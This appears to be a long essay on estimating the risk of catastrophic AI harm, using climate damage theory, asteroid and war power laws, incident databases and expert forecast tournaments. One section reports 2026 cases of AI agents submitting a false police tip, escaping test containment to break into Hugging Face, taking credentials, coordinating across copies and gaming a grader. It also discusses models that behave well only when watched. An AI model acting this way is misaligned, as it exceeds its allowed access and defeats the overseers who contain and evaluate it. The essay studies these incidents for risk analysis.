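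Extending a damage function is the closest match in climate science to extrapolating harm from AI. Current AI systems provide data only for the low end of the curve. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to adapt as AI improves, which would keep the curve fairly flat. Yudkowsky and Soares expect harm to rise suddenly once a system can prevent people from correcting it. Both curves can fit the same record of lawsuits, faulty code and cyberattacks. As with heat, another year of small losses would help less than evidence about the mechanism, such as whether a model behaves well only because it expects to be caught if it misbehaves.

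### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Weitzman also concluded that, under certain assumptions, the expected loss has no finite limit when people don't know how likely the extreme outcomes are. He called this result the dismal theorem.

Let *C* be future consumption after climate damage, as a multiple of today's, and let *Y* be its natural logarithm. *Y* is 0 if consumption stays the same and falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. Weitzman assumes that the value of extra consumption is proportional to *C*^(−*η*), where *η* measures people's aversion to risk, so extra consumption is worth more to people the poorer they are. With *η* = 2, a value he considers plausible, halving people's consumption makes an extra dollar four times as valuable to them.

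In his main example, *Y* follows a bell curve. If people knew the curve's width, the probability of a disaster would fall so quickly with its severity that the expected value of an extra dollar would be finite. But they have to estimate the width from a limited number of observations. Allowing for errors in that estimate turns the bell curve into Student's *t* distribution, which looks almost the same in the middle but has a heavy tail, where probabilities fall only as a power of the distance from the centre.

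The expected value of an extra dollar in the future is then

∫ *e*^(−*ηy*) *f*(*y*) d*y*,

where *f*(*y*) is the probability density of each outcome. As *y* falls, the first term grows exponentially while *f*(*y*) shrinks only as a power, so the integral is infinite. To take an example with *η* = 2 and a *t* distribution with ten degrees of freedom, moving from *y* = −10 to *y* = −20 makes an outcome about 1,400 times less likely but makes an extra dollar nearly 500 million times more valuable. More observations make the probabilities fall faster, but no finite number makes them fall fast enough. Taken literally, the result means that people should give up almost everything today to guarantee a little more consumption after a catastrophe.

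At *y* = −10, people would live on 1/22,000 of today's consumption, which nobody could survive. Weitzman therefore sets a floor on consumption, below which everyone is dead, and bases it on how much a society would pay to reduce the risk of its own destruction. The expected loss is then finite, but it depends on the value placed on survival. If a society values its survival at 100 times its consumption, his equations imply that it should give up a third of its consumption to remove a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life, rising to 83% if it values survival at 1,000 times its consumption. Nobody knows which value is right, though Weitzman presumes it is much higher than 100.

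To apply the theorem to climate, Weitzman needed probabilities for extreme warming. He averaged the upper limits from 22 studies and got a 5% chance that climate sensitivity exceeds 7°C. He then added the greenhouse gases that thawing soils might release, which increased *g* by only 0.067 but raised the 7°C threshold to 11.5°C. After rounding, he assumed a 5% chance of more than 10°C of eventual warming and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He called these figures "wildly uncertain", but argued that uncertainty about the probability of a disaster is a reason to take the disaster more seriously.

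### Nordhaus's reply

Nordhaus argues that a heavy tail alone does not make the expected loss infinite. In his simplified version of the theorem, the probability density of very low consumption is proportional to *C*^*k*, and a smaller *k* means a heavier tail. The expected value of an extra dollar is finite as long as *η* is less than *k* + 1. To estimate *k*, he looked at falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, many of them caused by wars or swings in commodity prices. Most of his estimates were between about 2.3 and 4.5. If *k* is 3, the theorem holds only if *η* is at least 4, twice the value Weitzman uses.

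This is an outside view of economic disasters, and like other outside views, it relies on past cases that may differ from the new one. Countries in the record could trade with the rest of the world and receive aid from it, which might not be possible in a global catastrophe. Nordhaus also uses ordinary disasters to judge the shape of the extreme tail, which Weitzman says no finite record can reveal.

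Nordhaus's objections to the temperature figures are stronger. If studies use at least partly independent data, combining them should give a narrower range than the average study does, so averaging their upper limits exaggerates the risk. Nordhaus also used a 400,000-year Antarctic ice core to estimate an upper limit on climate sensitivity. Carbon dioxide causes warming, but warming also releases carbon dioxide, so the relationship between the two in the ice overstates climate sensitivity. He therefore suggests ruling out values above about 12°C.

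Later evidence on climate sensitivity supports him. Sherwood and colleagues estimated only a 5% chance that it exceeds 4.7°C, or 5.7°C under their least favourable assumptions. Replacing many of their bell curves with heavy-tailed *t* distributions, much as Weitzman recommends, raised the 4.7°C figure only to 4.9°C. But their estimates exclude gases released by thawing soils, and Weitzman had already pointed out that damage could be extreme even if warming is limited. Under his steeper damage function, 6°C of warming would halve consumption.

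Nordhaus also points out that the theorem contains no policies. If the expected loss is enormous whatever people do, they can't choose a policy from its size alone. They need to know how much each policy would reduce it. If nothing could stop the worst asteroids, for example, those asteroids would not affect the choice between policies.

Nordhaus suggests a practical test, which he illustrates with building codes. Planners first decide how far from a fault to allow buildings by considering earthquakes that happen once a century. They then repeat the calculation with rarer and rarer earthquakes, and can stop if the safe distance settles. The dismal theorem describes the case where it never settles, and Nordhaus concludes that nobody has yet shown climate change to be such a case. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he cared far more about the simple ideas behind his approach than about its technicalities.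 Nordhaus's test leaves those ideas largely intact, because a decision can settle and still depend heavily on rare disasters.

### Where AI differs

Weitzman lists "runaway computer systems" among a handful of dangers whose worst cases might be comparable to those of climate change, and Nordhaus refers to "robotic enslavement". In 2009 Weitzman thought climate change was the most worrying item on his list. He reasoned that people can limit their estimate of a disaster either by observing similar events or by understanding why it is unlikely. For example, astronomers have observed asteroids, and he doubted that engineered crops would overrun wild plants because evolution has already tried countless genetic combinations. Superintelligence offers neither kind of reassurance, so by his reasoning it should be at least as worrying as climate change.

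Climate scientists can also measure carbon dioxide, a driver of warming. Instruments have tracked its level in the air continuously since 1958, and a tonne of it has the same effect whoever emits it. The nearest equivalent for AI is the amount of computation used to train a model. Developers can measure this too, but better training methods produce more capability from the same computation, and two equally capable models can behave very differently.

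Climate scientists also have the advantage of a usable baseline. They can project warming if nobody cuts emissions, then estimate how much a policy would reduce it. Sherwood and colleagues expect about 3.5°C of warming between 1995 and the late twenty-first century under the highest of four standard emissions scenarios, and 1.0°C under the lowest. Choosing the baseline still takes judgement. People have often presented the highest scenario as business as usual, but Sherwood and colleagues consider it a worst case.

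AI has no such baseline, because making a system controllable is part of making it useful. A coal power station produces the same electricity whether or not its owner captures the carbon dioxide, but a coding assistant that ignores instructions is a bad product. A forecast that assumed no work on control would therefore describe systems that few people would buy.

This gives developers a reason to fix the failures that customers notice, but less reason to check whether a model behaves well only while it expects its grader to reward good behaviour, since such a model may sell just as well. Forecasters could therefore build a partial baseline by assuming that developers do only the work on control that helps sell their products. They would still have to decide where ordinary engineering ends and extra safety work begins, and that boundary would move as customers gave AI systems more important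 jobs.

Researchers have not agreed on a measure of harm from AI. Climate economists convert damage into lost consumption, which is crude but lets them compare policies. For AI, one forecaster may count deaths, another may add up financial losses, and a third may estimate the chance that people permanently lose control. The same outcome can be a harm on one measure and a benefit on another. For example, an AI system that peacefully took permanent control might raise consumption for everyone.

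### What a theory of AI harm would have to measure

A theory comparable to climate science would start with a pre-release measure of the abilities that could make a system harmful, such as breaking into computers or avoiding shutdown. It would also need an equivalent of climate sensitivity, perhaps the change in how often systems act against their developers' intentions when that measure rises by a fixed amount. Højmark and colleagues measured something similar when they tracked reward-seeking in o3, but nobody knows whether another training run would show the same trend.

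Researchers would also have to measure this response in several ways that don't share the same weakness. A model that recognises tests could distort every behavioural test, just as one doubtful assumption could affect several estimates of climate sensitivity. Studies of the model's internal activity and records of its behaviour in real use might reveal the distortion, if the model couldn't influence them too.

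A damage function for AI would have to estimate how much harm a failure causes. That depends on what the system has access to, how many copies are running and how quickly people can stop them. Deaths, financial losses and permanent loss of control should have separate estimates, so that a small expected financial loss does not obscure the chance of irreversible harm. Physical limits could cap some of these harms. For instance, the number of available chips limits how many copies of a system can run, although the same chips could run more copies of a more efficient system.

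Developers could start testing such a theory before it was complete. Before evaluating each new model, they could publish a forecast, based on earlier models, of how often it will misbehave. Climate modellers did much the same in the 1970s, when they published projections of warming that later measurements could have contradicted.

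## Whether small AI incidents can predict the size of large ones

Astronomers can estimate the rate of catastrophic asteroid impacts from small ones because several conditions hold. Records of small AI incidents would have to meet similar conditions to predict the size of large ones.

### From fireballs to global disasters

American satellites that watch for nuclear explosions also detect the flash when a rock a few metres wide blows up in the atmosphere. In 2002 the astronomer Peter Brown and colleagues used 300 of these flashes, collected over eight and a half years, to estimate how many impacts a year release at least *E* kilotons of energy:

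*N*(*E*) = 3.7 × *E*^(−0.9).

According to this formula, impacts with ten times the energy are about one-eighth as frequent. Explosions of at least one kiloton happen nearly four times a year, and those of at least ten megatons about once in 1,000 years. An explosion of roughly ten megatons flattened about 2,000 square kilometres of Siberian forest in 1908.

An asteroid one kilometre wide, which could disrupt the climate worldwide, would release about 70 million kilotons. Extending the formula to that energy gives one such impact every three million years. Astronomers can check this because they have found nearly all the asteroids of that size that pass near the Earth, and their count implies an impact about every 500,000 years. The formula therefore underestimates the frequency by a factor of about six, which is a small error for an energy more than ten million times that of a typical flash.

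Five conditions make the method work:

1. Large and small impacts have the same cause. Most small asteroids are fragments of larger ones, and gravity brings both to the Earth in the same way.
2. Observers miss few impacts and know how long they have been watching.
3. Energy measures impacts of every size, and physicists can work out the damage from it.
4. The rate barely changes over thousands of years, and asteroids don't react to anything people do.
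5. Telescopes provide a separate count of the largest objects.

Astronomers extrapolate from the energy of past asteroid impacts rather than from the deaths they caused. The 2013 explosion over Chelyabinsk in Russia released the energy of around 500 kilotons of TNT and injured about 1,500 people, but killed nobody. Earlier death tolls would provide almost no data for predicting the worst impact.

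### How much depends on the exponent

The asteroid formula is a power law, and the death tolls of several kinds of disaster follow one approximately. For events that kill at least *x*₀ people, the chance that the number of deaths *X* exceeds some larger number *x* is

*P*(*X* > *x*) = (*x*/*x*₀)^(−*a*).

The exponent *a* determines how quickly events become rarer as they get larger, and a smaller *a* means a heavier tail. If *a* is 1, an event ten times as deadly is ten times as rare, which is close to what Steinhardt found for wars, famines and epidemics.

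If the death tolls of AI accidents that kill at least 100 people followed a power law with exponent *a*, the chance that such an accident kills more than a billion people would be 10,000,000^(−*a*), because a billion is ten million times 100. The table shows the results for three values of *a*. Its averages count any death toll above 8 billion as 8 billion, because otherwise the average would be infinite whenever *a* is 1 or less.

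| Exponent *a* | Median deaths | Chance of more than a billion deaths | Average deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 400 | 3 in 10,000 | 1.8 million |
| 1 | 200 | 1 in 10 million | 1,900 |
| 1.5 | 160 | 3 in 100 billion | 300 |

The typical accident is fairly similar in all three rows, but the chance of a billion deaths differs by a factor of ten million between the top and bottom rows. Someone with a short record of ordinary accidents would struggle to tell which row applied.

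Statisticians usually estimate *a* by dividing the number of events by the sum of ln(*x*/*x*₀) across those events. The standard error is about *a* divided by the square root of the number of events. If ten accidents gave an estimate of 1, the range within one standard error would be 0.68 to 1.32, and the chance of a billion deaths would range from 1 in 60,000 to 1 in 1.6 billion. With 100 accidents, the highest and lowest chances would still differ by a factor of 25.

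These figures also assume that the same power law holds from 100 deaths to a billion, which might not be true. Most accidents can harm only people nearby, so very large ones could be rarer than the formula implies, but they could be more common if an AI system could copy itself and keep causing harm. Without data, people can only use judgement to estimate how likely very large accidents are, as forecasters do when they estimate the chance of AI losses above increasingly high thresholds.

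### The dispute over war deaths

Researchers have tried this kind of extrapolation with wars, which have a much longer record than AI. The English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson noticed in the 1940s that the sizes of wars roughly follow a power law. In 2018 the computer scientist Aaron Clauset fitted a power law to wars between states from 1823 to 2003. For wars with more than about 7,000 battle deaths, the exponent was 0.53. From this fit, he estimated a median wait of about 1,300 years for a war with a billion battle deaths, with a range from about 400 to more than 11,000 years.

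This estimate is for a war with a billion battle deaths, about 60 times as many as the Second World War, the deadliest in the data, which had about 17 million. Armies with rifles and artillery could hardly have killed that many people. Countries with nuclear weapons might, but almost none of the deaths in the data came from nuclear weapons. The estimate therefore depends on the assumption that the pattern would stay the same when the weapons change.

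Researchers also disagree about whether the pattern has already changed. The psychologist Steven Pinker has argued that war has declined, citing among other evidence that great powers have not fought each other since the 1950s. Clauset found that this peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years before anyone could distinguish it statistically from chance. But Céline Cunen, Nils Lid Hjort and Håvard Mokleiv Nygård, who modelled smaller wars as well as the largest, found in 2020 that wars had probably become less deadly, most likely from around 1950.

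The average is just as hard to estimate. Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb modeled 2,000 years of conflict, capping the deaths from any one war at the world's population. They concluded that the average death toll in the historical record is far below the true average, because the record is missing most of the rare wars that would contribute most to it. Insurers with short records face the same problem, and even 2,000 years of wars is too short a record to avoid it.

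### What AI incident databases count

The AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, collects reports of events in which an AI system allegedly harmed people, property or the environment, or nearly did. Contributors submit reports, mostly news stories, and editors group those that describe the same event. Entries include wrongful arrests after faulty face matches, scams that use cloned voices, and crashes of self-driving cars. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that automatically searches news articles for such incidents.

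Collections of AI incidents are useful for learning what can go wrong, but they are a poor basis for estimating rates. They include an event only if a journalist hears about it and knows that AI was involved. A chatbot that insults a customer may make the news, while a bank's software can turn down thousands of people without any of them finding out why.

The number of opportunities for harm also keeps changing. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 incidents from the database for 2024, 56% more than the year before. If people used AI three times as much in 2024 as in 2023, the number of incidents per use would have fallen by almost half. The rise could also be due only to reporters' growing interest in AI. An insurer can divide claims by the number of houses it insures, but nobody has counted how many decisions AI systems make or measured how much people rely on them.

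Deciding what counts as AI can matter even more. One early entry in the database concerns flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, which contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. Many engineers would call that software ordinary automation. In an invented example, nine other fatal accidents give an exponent of exactly 1. Adding the 737 MAX entry as a tenth accident with 346 deaths would lower the exponent to 0.67 and raise the calculated chance that a fatal accident kills a billion people more than 800-fold.

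### AI agents on real systems in 2026

On July 18, 2026, a Claude model was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages for Anthropic. On a Philadelphia police page, it filled in a form to suggest that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The site's records marked the tip as spam, and it never reached the police. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, more than eleven weeks later, so no incident database could have included the case before then.

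Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other cases from the company's tests and internal work. In some, Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and in others it got around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. It attributes most of the behaviour to what it calls persistence, meaning that Claude works around an obstacle instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task as given.

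The same July, OpenAI models broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing their hacking skills with some safeguards reduced, and the models were supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the models got onto the internet and looked for answers to the test. Many copies of the models shared discoveries and divided the work, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately. Most already had the correct answers but believed the grader would also check how they had found them. The grader did not check this, so the intrusion did not raise their scores.

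The models obtained limited private data and credentials for internal systems, and copied some private test material into a public dataset. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data or products, and calls the incident a "warning shot". Others dispute how to describe it. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American that the agent had not gone rogue, because it did what it was asked, by cheating. A database could therefore list the same event as a loss of control or as a badly contained test.

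It is also unclear how many events to count. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the agents in the breach carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. This would count as one event in an estimate of how often AI companies lose control of a test, but as thousands in an estimate of how often a model takes a forbidden action.

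Anthropic's search for intrusions shows how much the measured rate of incidents depends on which transcripts people search. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models online. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and the fourth in transcripts it had overlooked. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from other kinds of work, and found the same four cases and no others as serious.

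Three cases in 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000, whereas four in 481 million is one in 120 million. Neither figure measures how often Claude breaks into computers in ordinary use, because the smaller search covered tests that asked for hacking and the larger one included many tasks that gave Claude no reason to attack anything. The four cases are also not independent evidence, because they all came from tests that one outside partner had built. Fixing the configuration of those tests could prevent similar cases without making the models any safer.

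### A mechanism without a frequency

A single incident can prove that a behaviour is possible. The Hugging Face intrusion showed that AI agents can break into another company's computers when nobody has told them to, which was reasonable to doubt before July 2026. It also gave investigators some idea of when such behaviour is likely. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other, so developers have good reason to watch models closely when a task may be impossible.

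These cases provide almost no information about how often such behaviour would kill many people. None of them killed anyone, and an event with no deaths cannot help fit a power law for deaths, which begins at some positive number *x*₀. Researchers could instead measure the number of computers affected or the cost of repairs, as astronomers measure energy, but no physical law converts these numbers into deaths. A break-in at one hospital could kill more people than a break-in at a thousand web servers, which may only disrupt a company for a week.

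The intrusion can still change an estimate made by multiplying the probabilities of separate steps. Suppose someone thought a catastrophe required agents to break out of a test unprompted (50%), then keep control of important systems despite attempts to stop them (2%), and then cause mass deaths (10%). The probability of all three is 0.1%. The intrusion makes the first step certain, which doubles the total to 0.2%. Only evidence about the other two steps could change the estimate more.

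The limited evidence about the second step is mixed. OpenAI began stopping the test runs on July 19, the day a security alert led it to investigate. But in late May one of its teams had seen agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet, and the people who handled an earlier security incident in July did not understand how serious it was. People eventually regained control, though those who expect a discontinuity would reply that a much more capable system might have prevented that.

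In industrial safety, the number of small accidents can be a poor guide to the risk of large ones. In 1931 the American insurance investigator Herbert Heinrich proposed that for every major injury at work there are about 29 minor ones and 300 accidents without injury, and many companies concluded that reducing small accidents would prevent large ones. BP's refinery at Texas City had a good record on personal injuries before an explosion killed 15 people there in 2005. An independent panel later found that BP had wrongly treated low injury rates as a sign that its chemical processes were safe. Slips and falls have different causes from explosions, so preventing them did little to reduce the risk of an explosion.

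Some small AI incidents may have the same causes as larger ones. A false tip to the police and a break-in at Hugging Face both happened partly because models kept going when they should have stopped, so reducing that tendency would probably help with more serious versions of either. But wrongful arrests and invented legal citations come from inaccurate outputs, and a fall in their number would be little evidence of whether a capable system would resist being switched off.

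### Forecasting rare behaviour in one model

Extrapolation works better for the narrower question of how often one model will misbehave when many more people use it. A developer might test a model with 1,000 queries and then release it to people who send billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to predict failures too rare to appear in the test.

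The same query can produce different answers. A model may refuse a dangerous request 9,999 times and comply once. Jones and colleagues therefore estimate each query's probability of success, however small, instead of recording whether it succeeded. They then look only at the most dangerous queries in the test. Under fairly general conditions, the mathematics of extreme values implies that the highest probabilities follow a predictable pattern as the number of queries grows. If *Q*(*n*) is the probability that only one query in *n* reaches, −ln *Q*(*n*) falls as a power of *n*.

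In an invented example, the most dangerous query in 100 has a one in 10^6 chance of producing the harmful answer, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a one in 10^4 chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in queries, the most dangerous query in 10,000 will have about a 0.2% chance of producing the harmful answer, and the most dangerous in 100,000 about 1.7%. The developer would have seen no failures in the test but could still predict that someone would soon find a query that produces the harmful answer.

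Jones and colleagues tested whether a small set of queries can predict the most dangerous query in a much larger set. They used requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and several versions of Claude. From 900 queries, they forecast the probability that the most dangerous of 90,000 would elicit harmful information, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Over a wider set of tests, including some that started from only 100 queries, the share fell to 72%. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the misses were large. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the queries rather than the most dangerous ones.

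The researchers also studied whether a model would choose to seek power, avoid being switched off or copy itself elsewhere. They varied the instructions that set up the model as, for example, a business or medical assistant, and forecast how many sets of instructions would lead it to pick the harmful option. The forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of about 11, compared with more than 10,000 for the simpler method. But the tests used multiple-choice questions, and a model may behave differently when it has a real task and real tools.

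The method meets several of the conditions that help astronomers. The model stays the same, the researchers draw both the small and large sets of queries from the same source, and they can check their forecasts by running the larger set. But once a company releases a model, people invent new ways to get around its safeguards and use it for things nobody tested. Jones and colleagues did not study such changes. Their largest forecasts covered 1,000 times as many queries as the test, whereas a forecast from 1,000 queries to a billion would cover a million times as many. They expect the method to extend that far, but haven't been able to check.

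Even a perfect forecast of this kind would show how often a model behaves in a certain way, rather than how much harm the behaviour causes. It would also apply only to that model, so a developer would have to repeat the measurements for the next one.

### How quickly the systems change

Developers replace their models long before they can collect a useful record of accidents. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, measures their progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. In its first dataset, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months on METR's tasks, which are mostly about software. The best models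 had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

Doubling every seven months means growing a little over threefold in a year, while doubling every 3.6 months means growing tenfold. The growth rate of the time horizons seems more certain than their length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

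Researchers can combine this year's asteroid impacts with those from 1995 because asteroids have not changed. At the current pace, two years of AI incidents would involve systems whose time horizons differ by a factor of 100. Collecting more cases reduces the random error in an estimated exponent, but if the exponent is changing, the older cases can make the estimate worse. A statistician could avoid this by using only incidents from the latest models, but would then have very few serious ones to count.

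A longer time horizon does not by itself make a system more harmful. Better models may make fewer careless mistakes, but they can also carry out attacks that earlier models could not finish. If each year the number of incidents halved and the average harm per incident grew tenfold, a database that counted incidents would show steady improvement while expected harm rose fivefold a year.

Researchers could look for such a change by recording, for every serious incident, the model involved, what it had access to and how many similar runs had no incident. They could then fit a severity distribution to one generation of models and test how well it predicts the harm from the next. Developers already hold most of these data, as Anthropic's search of its own transcripts showed, but outsiders see only the cases that companies choose to publish.

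## Whether forecasting skill carries over to unprecedented harm

When people can't count past cases, they can still ask skilled forecasters for a probability. Researchers measure that skill partly by calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. For example, about a fifth of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster calls 20% likely will happen. Superforecasters have a proven record on short-range questions, but nobody has one on AI catastrophes. Since 2022, researchers have run several large exercises in expert elicitation, a structured way to get probabilities from specialists when data are missing. People can now check some of the shorter-range forecasts from these exercises.

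### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Philip Tetlock co-founded, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to a summary by Hadshar and the institute, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part, and about 30 of the experts specialised in AI. Participants worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and could win prizes for good ones. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or reduce the world's population below 5,000, by 2100. The median estimate was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters.

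Opinions also varied widely within the groups. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more and another quarter said 0.25% or less, according to Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*. Few people changed their minds after months of argument. Ordinary surveys have given figures closer to the experts'. IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024) reports that 2,778 AI researchers typically put the chance of extinction at 5%.

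The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so they used reciprocal scoring, in which participants predicted what the other forecasters would say and the best predictors scored highest. The top fifth of superforecasters on this measure gave a median probability of 0.088% for extinction by 2100, and the top fifth of AI experts, just five people, gave 0.24%. This might mean that better forecasters worry less, although superforecasters' scores may partly reflect how well they know their colleagues. They did better than experts only at predicting other superforecasters, who are a fairly small community and often discuss forecasts with each other.

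### A second attempt to agree

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people sceptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts concerned about it. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, but many participants did not attribute their changes to the arguments they had heard.

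The two groups disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass humans at everything, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would stay difficult, and how well society would respond. Misunderstanding doesn't explain why they failed to converge, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. They also agreed that powerful AI is possible, and both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100.

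The groups also started from different reference classes. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group thought of the large mammals that died out after humans arrived. They could not establish which comparison was right in eight weeks of discussion.

### What counts as a catastrophe

The institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same group of experts repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes early results, when the panel had 339 experts. In the ninth wave, in May and June 2026, the institute asked the experts for the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the people alive within a five-year period. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports median answers of 0.3% by 2030, 2% by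 2050 and 5% by 2100.

Another exercise produced much higher estimates. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revise their answers. In this study, 272 experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds in late 2025, dividing their probability for each among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Assuming nobody adopted new safeguards, they gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030. They put the chance of catastrophe from AI systems with dangerous capabilities at 21.5%.

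That is about 70 times LEAP's 0.3%, but the two groups were estimating different events. In the Delphi study, a catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses (which a single hurricane can cause), or civilisation-scale damage to things like democracy and privacy. LEAP's threshold was about 800 million deaths.

LEAP also asked about a smaller event, so the effect of the threshold can be seen within one panel. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The experts thought that such an event, if it happens, has a one in four chance of coming by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about 15%. This is 50 times LEAP's estimate for the larger catastrophe at nearly the same date, and it falls within the range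 of the Delphi results. The difference in how the two exercises define the event could therefore explain most of the gap between them.

The financial thresholds are especially hard to compare. The Delphi study equates $100 billion with a million deaths, or $100,000 per death, while LEAP equates the same sum with 50 deaths, or $2 billion per death. One Delphi panellist, quoted in PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*, objected that if 200 graphic designers each lost a year's pay of $50,000, the damage would pass $1 million even if everyone else benefited. By the same reasoning, two million such workers would lose $100 billion, which would count as a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may not be equivalent and that small changes could move some risks above or below 10%.

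The Delphi figures are also averages, which a few high answers can raise. If nine people say 2% and one says 90%, the average is 10.8% but the median is 2%. The 24 risks overlap, so adding their figures would count some harms more than once. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon would fit at least two of the categories.

The tournament and LEAP are easier to compare, because both asked about the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

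| Group | AI causes | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Over 10% of people to die | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Over 10% of people to die | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | Over 10% of people to die | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |

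Superforecasters and experts in the tournament answered the same questions, so different definitions can't explain the gap between them. The experts' probability of harm by 2100 was nearly six times the superforecasters' for the smaller catastrophe and eight times for extinction. The gap may not be specific to AI, because nuclear experts in the survey by Williams and colleagues also gave a probability five times the superforecasters'. The estimate also depends on which experts are chosen. LEAP's experts gave less than half the 2022 experts' probability for 2050, even though AI had since advanced faster than most people expected.

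In the project with the sceptics and the concerned group, the gap nearly disappeared when the question covered a longer period and more kinds of harm. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. The sceptics expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in about 2450, and the concerned group in about 2045. Much of their disagreement is therefore about when AI will cause serious harm, although the results don't show how much of the convergence came from each change to the question.

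### How forecasts of AI progress turned out

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities participants had given to four AI results that occurred. Three were scores on standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and the fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

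| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics test (MATH) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| General knowledge test (MMLU) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Reading test (QuALITY) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If the four results were independent, they would together be about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But one surprise, the rapid improvement of language models, could explain all four. In that case, the evidence would favour the experts by perhaps only a factor of two to four.

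Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, so they don't seem to underestimate new technology in general. The experts' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

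Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about slow trends or unlikely events that did not happen. A rule that assumes no change would also have a perfect record on extinction until extinction happened. Participants' accuracy on the short-range questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-range risk, so the results don't show whether the worried or the unworried forecasters are more reliable.

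Most later forecasts of AI progress were also too low. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd compares forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, and AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the LEAP panel, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, but it had scored 94% by September.

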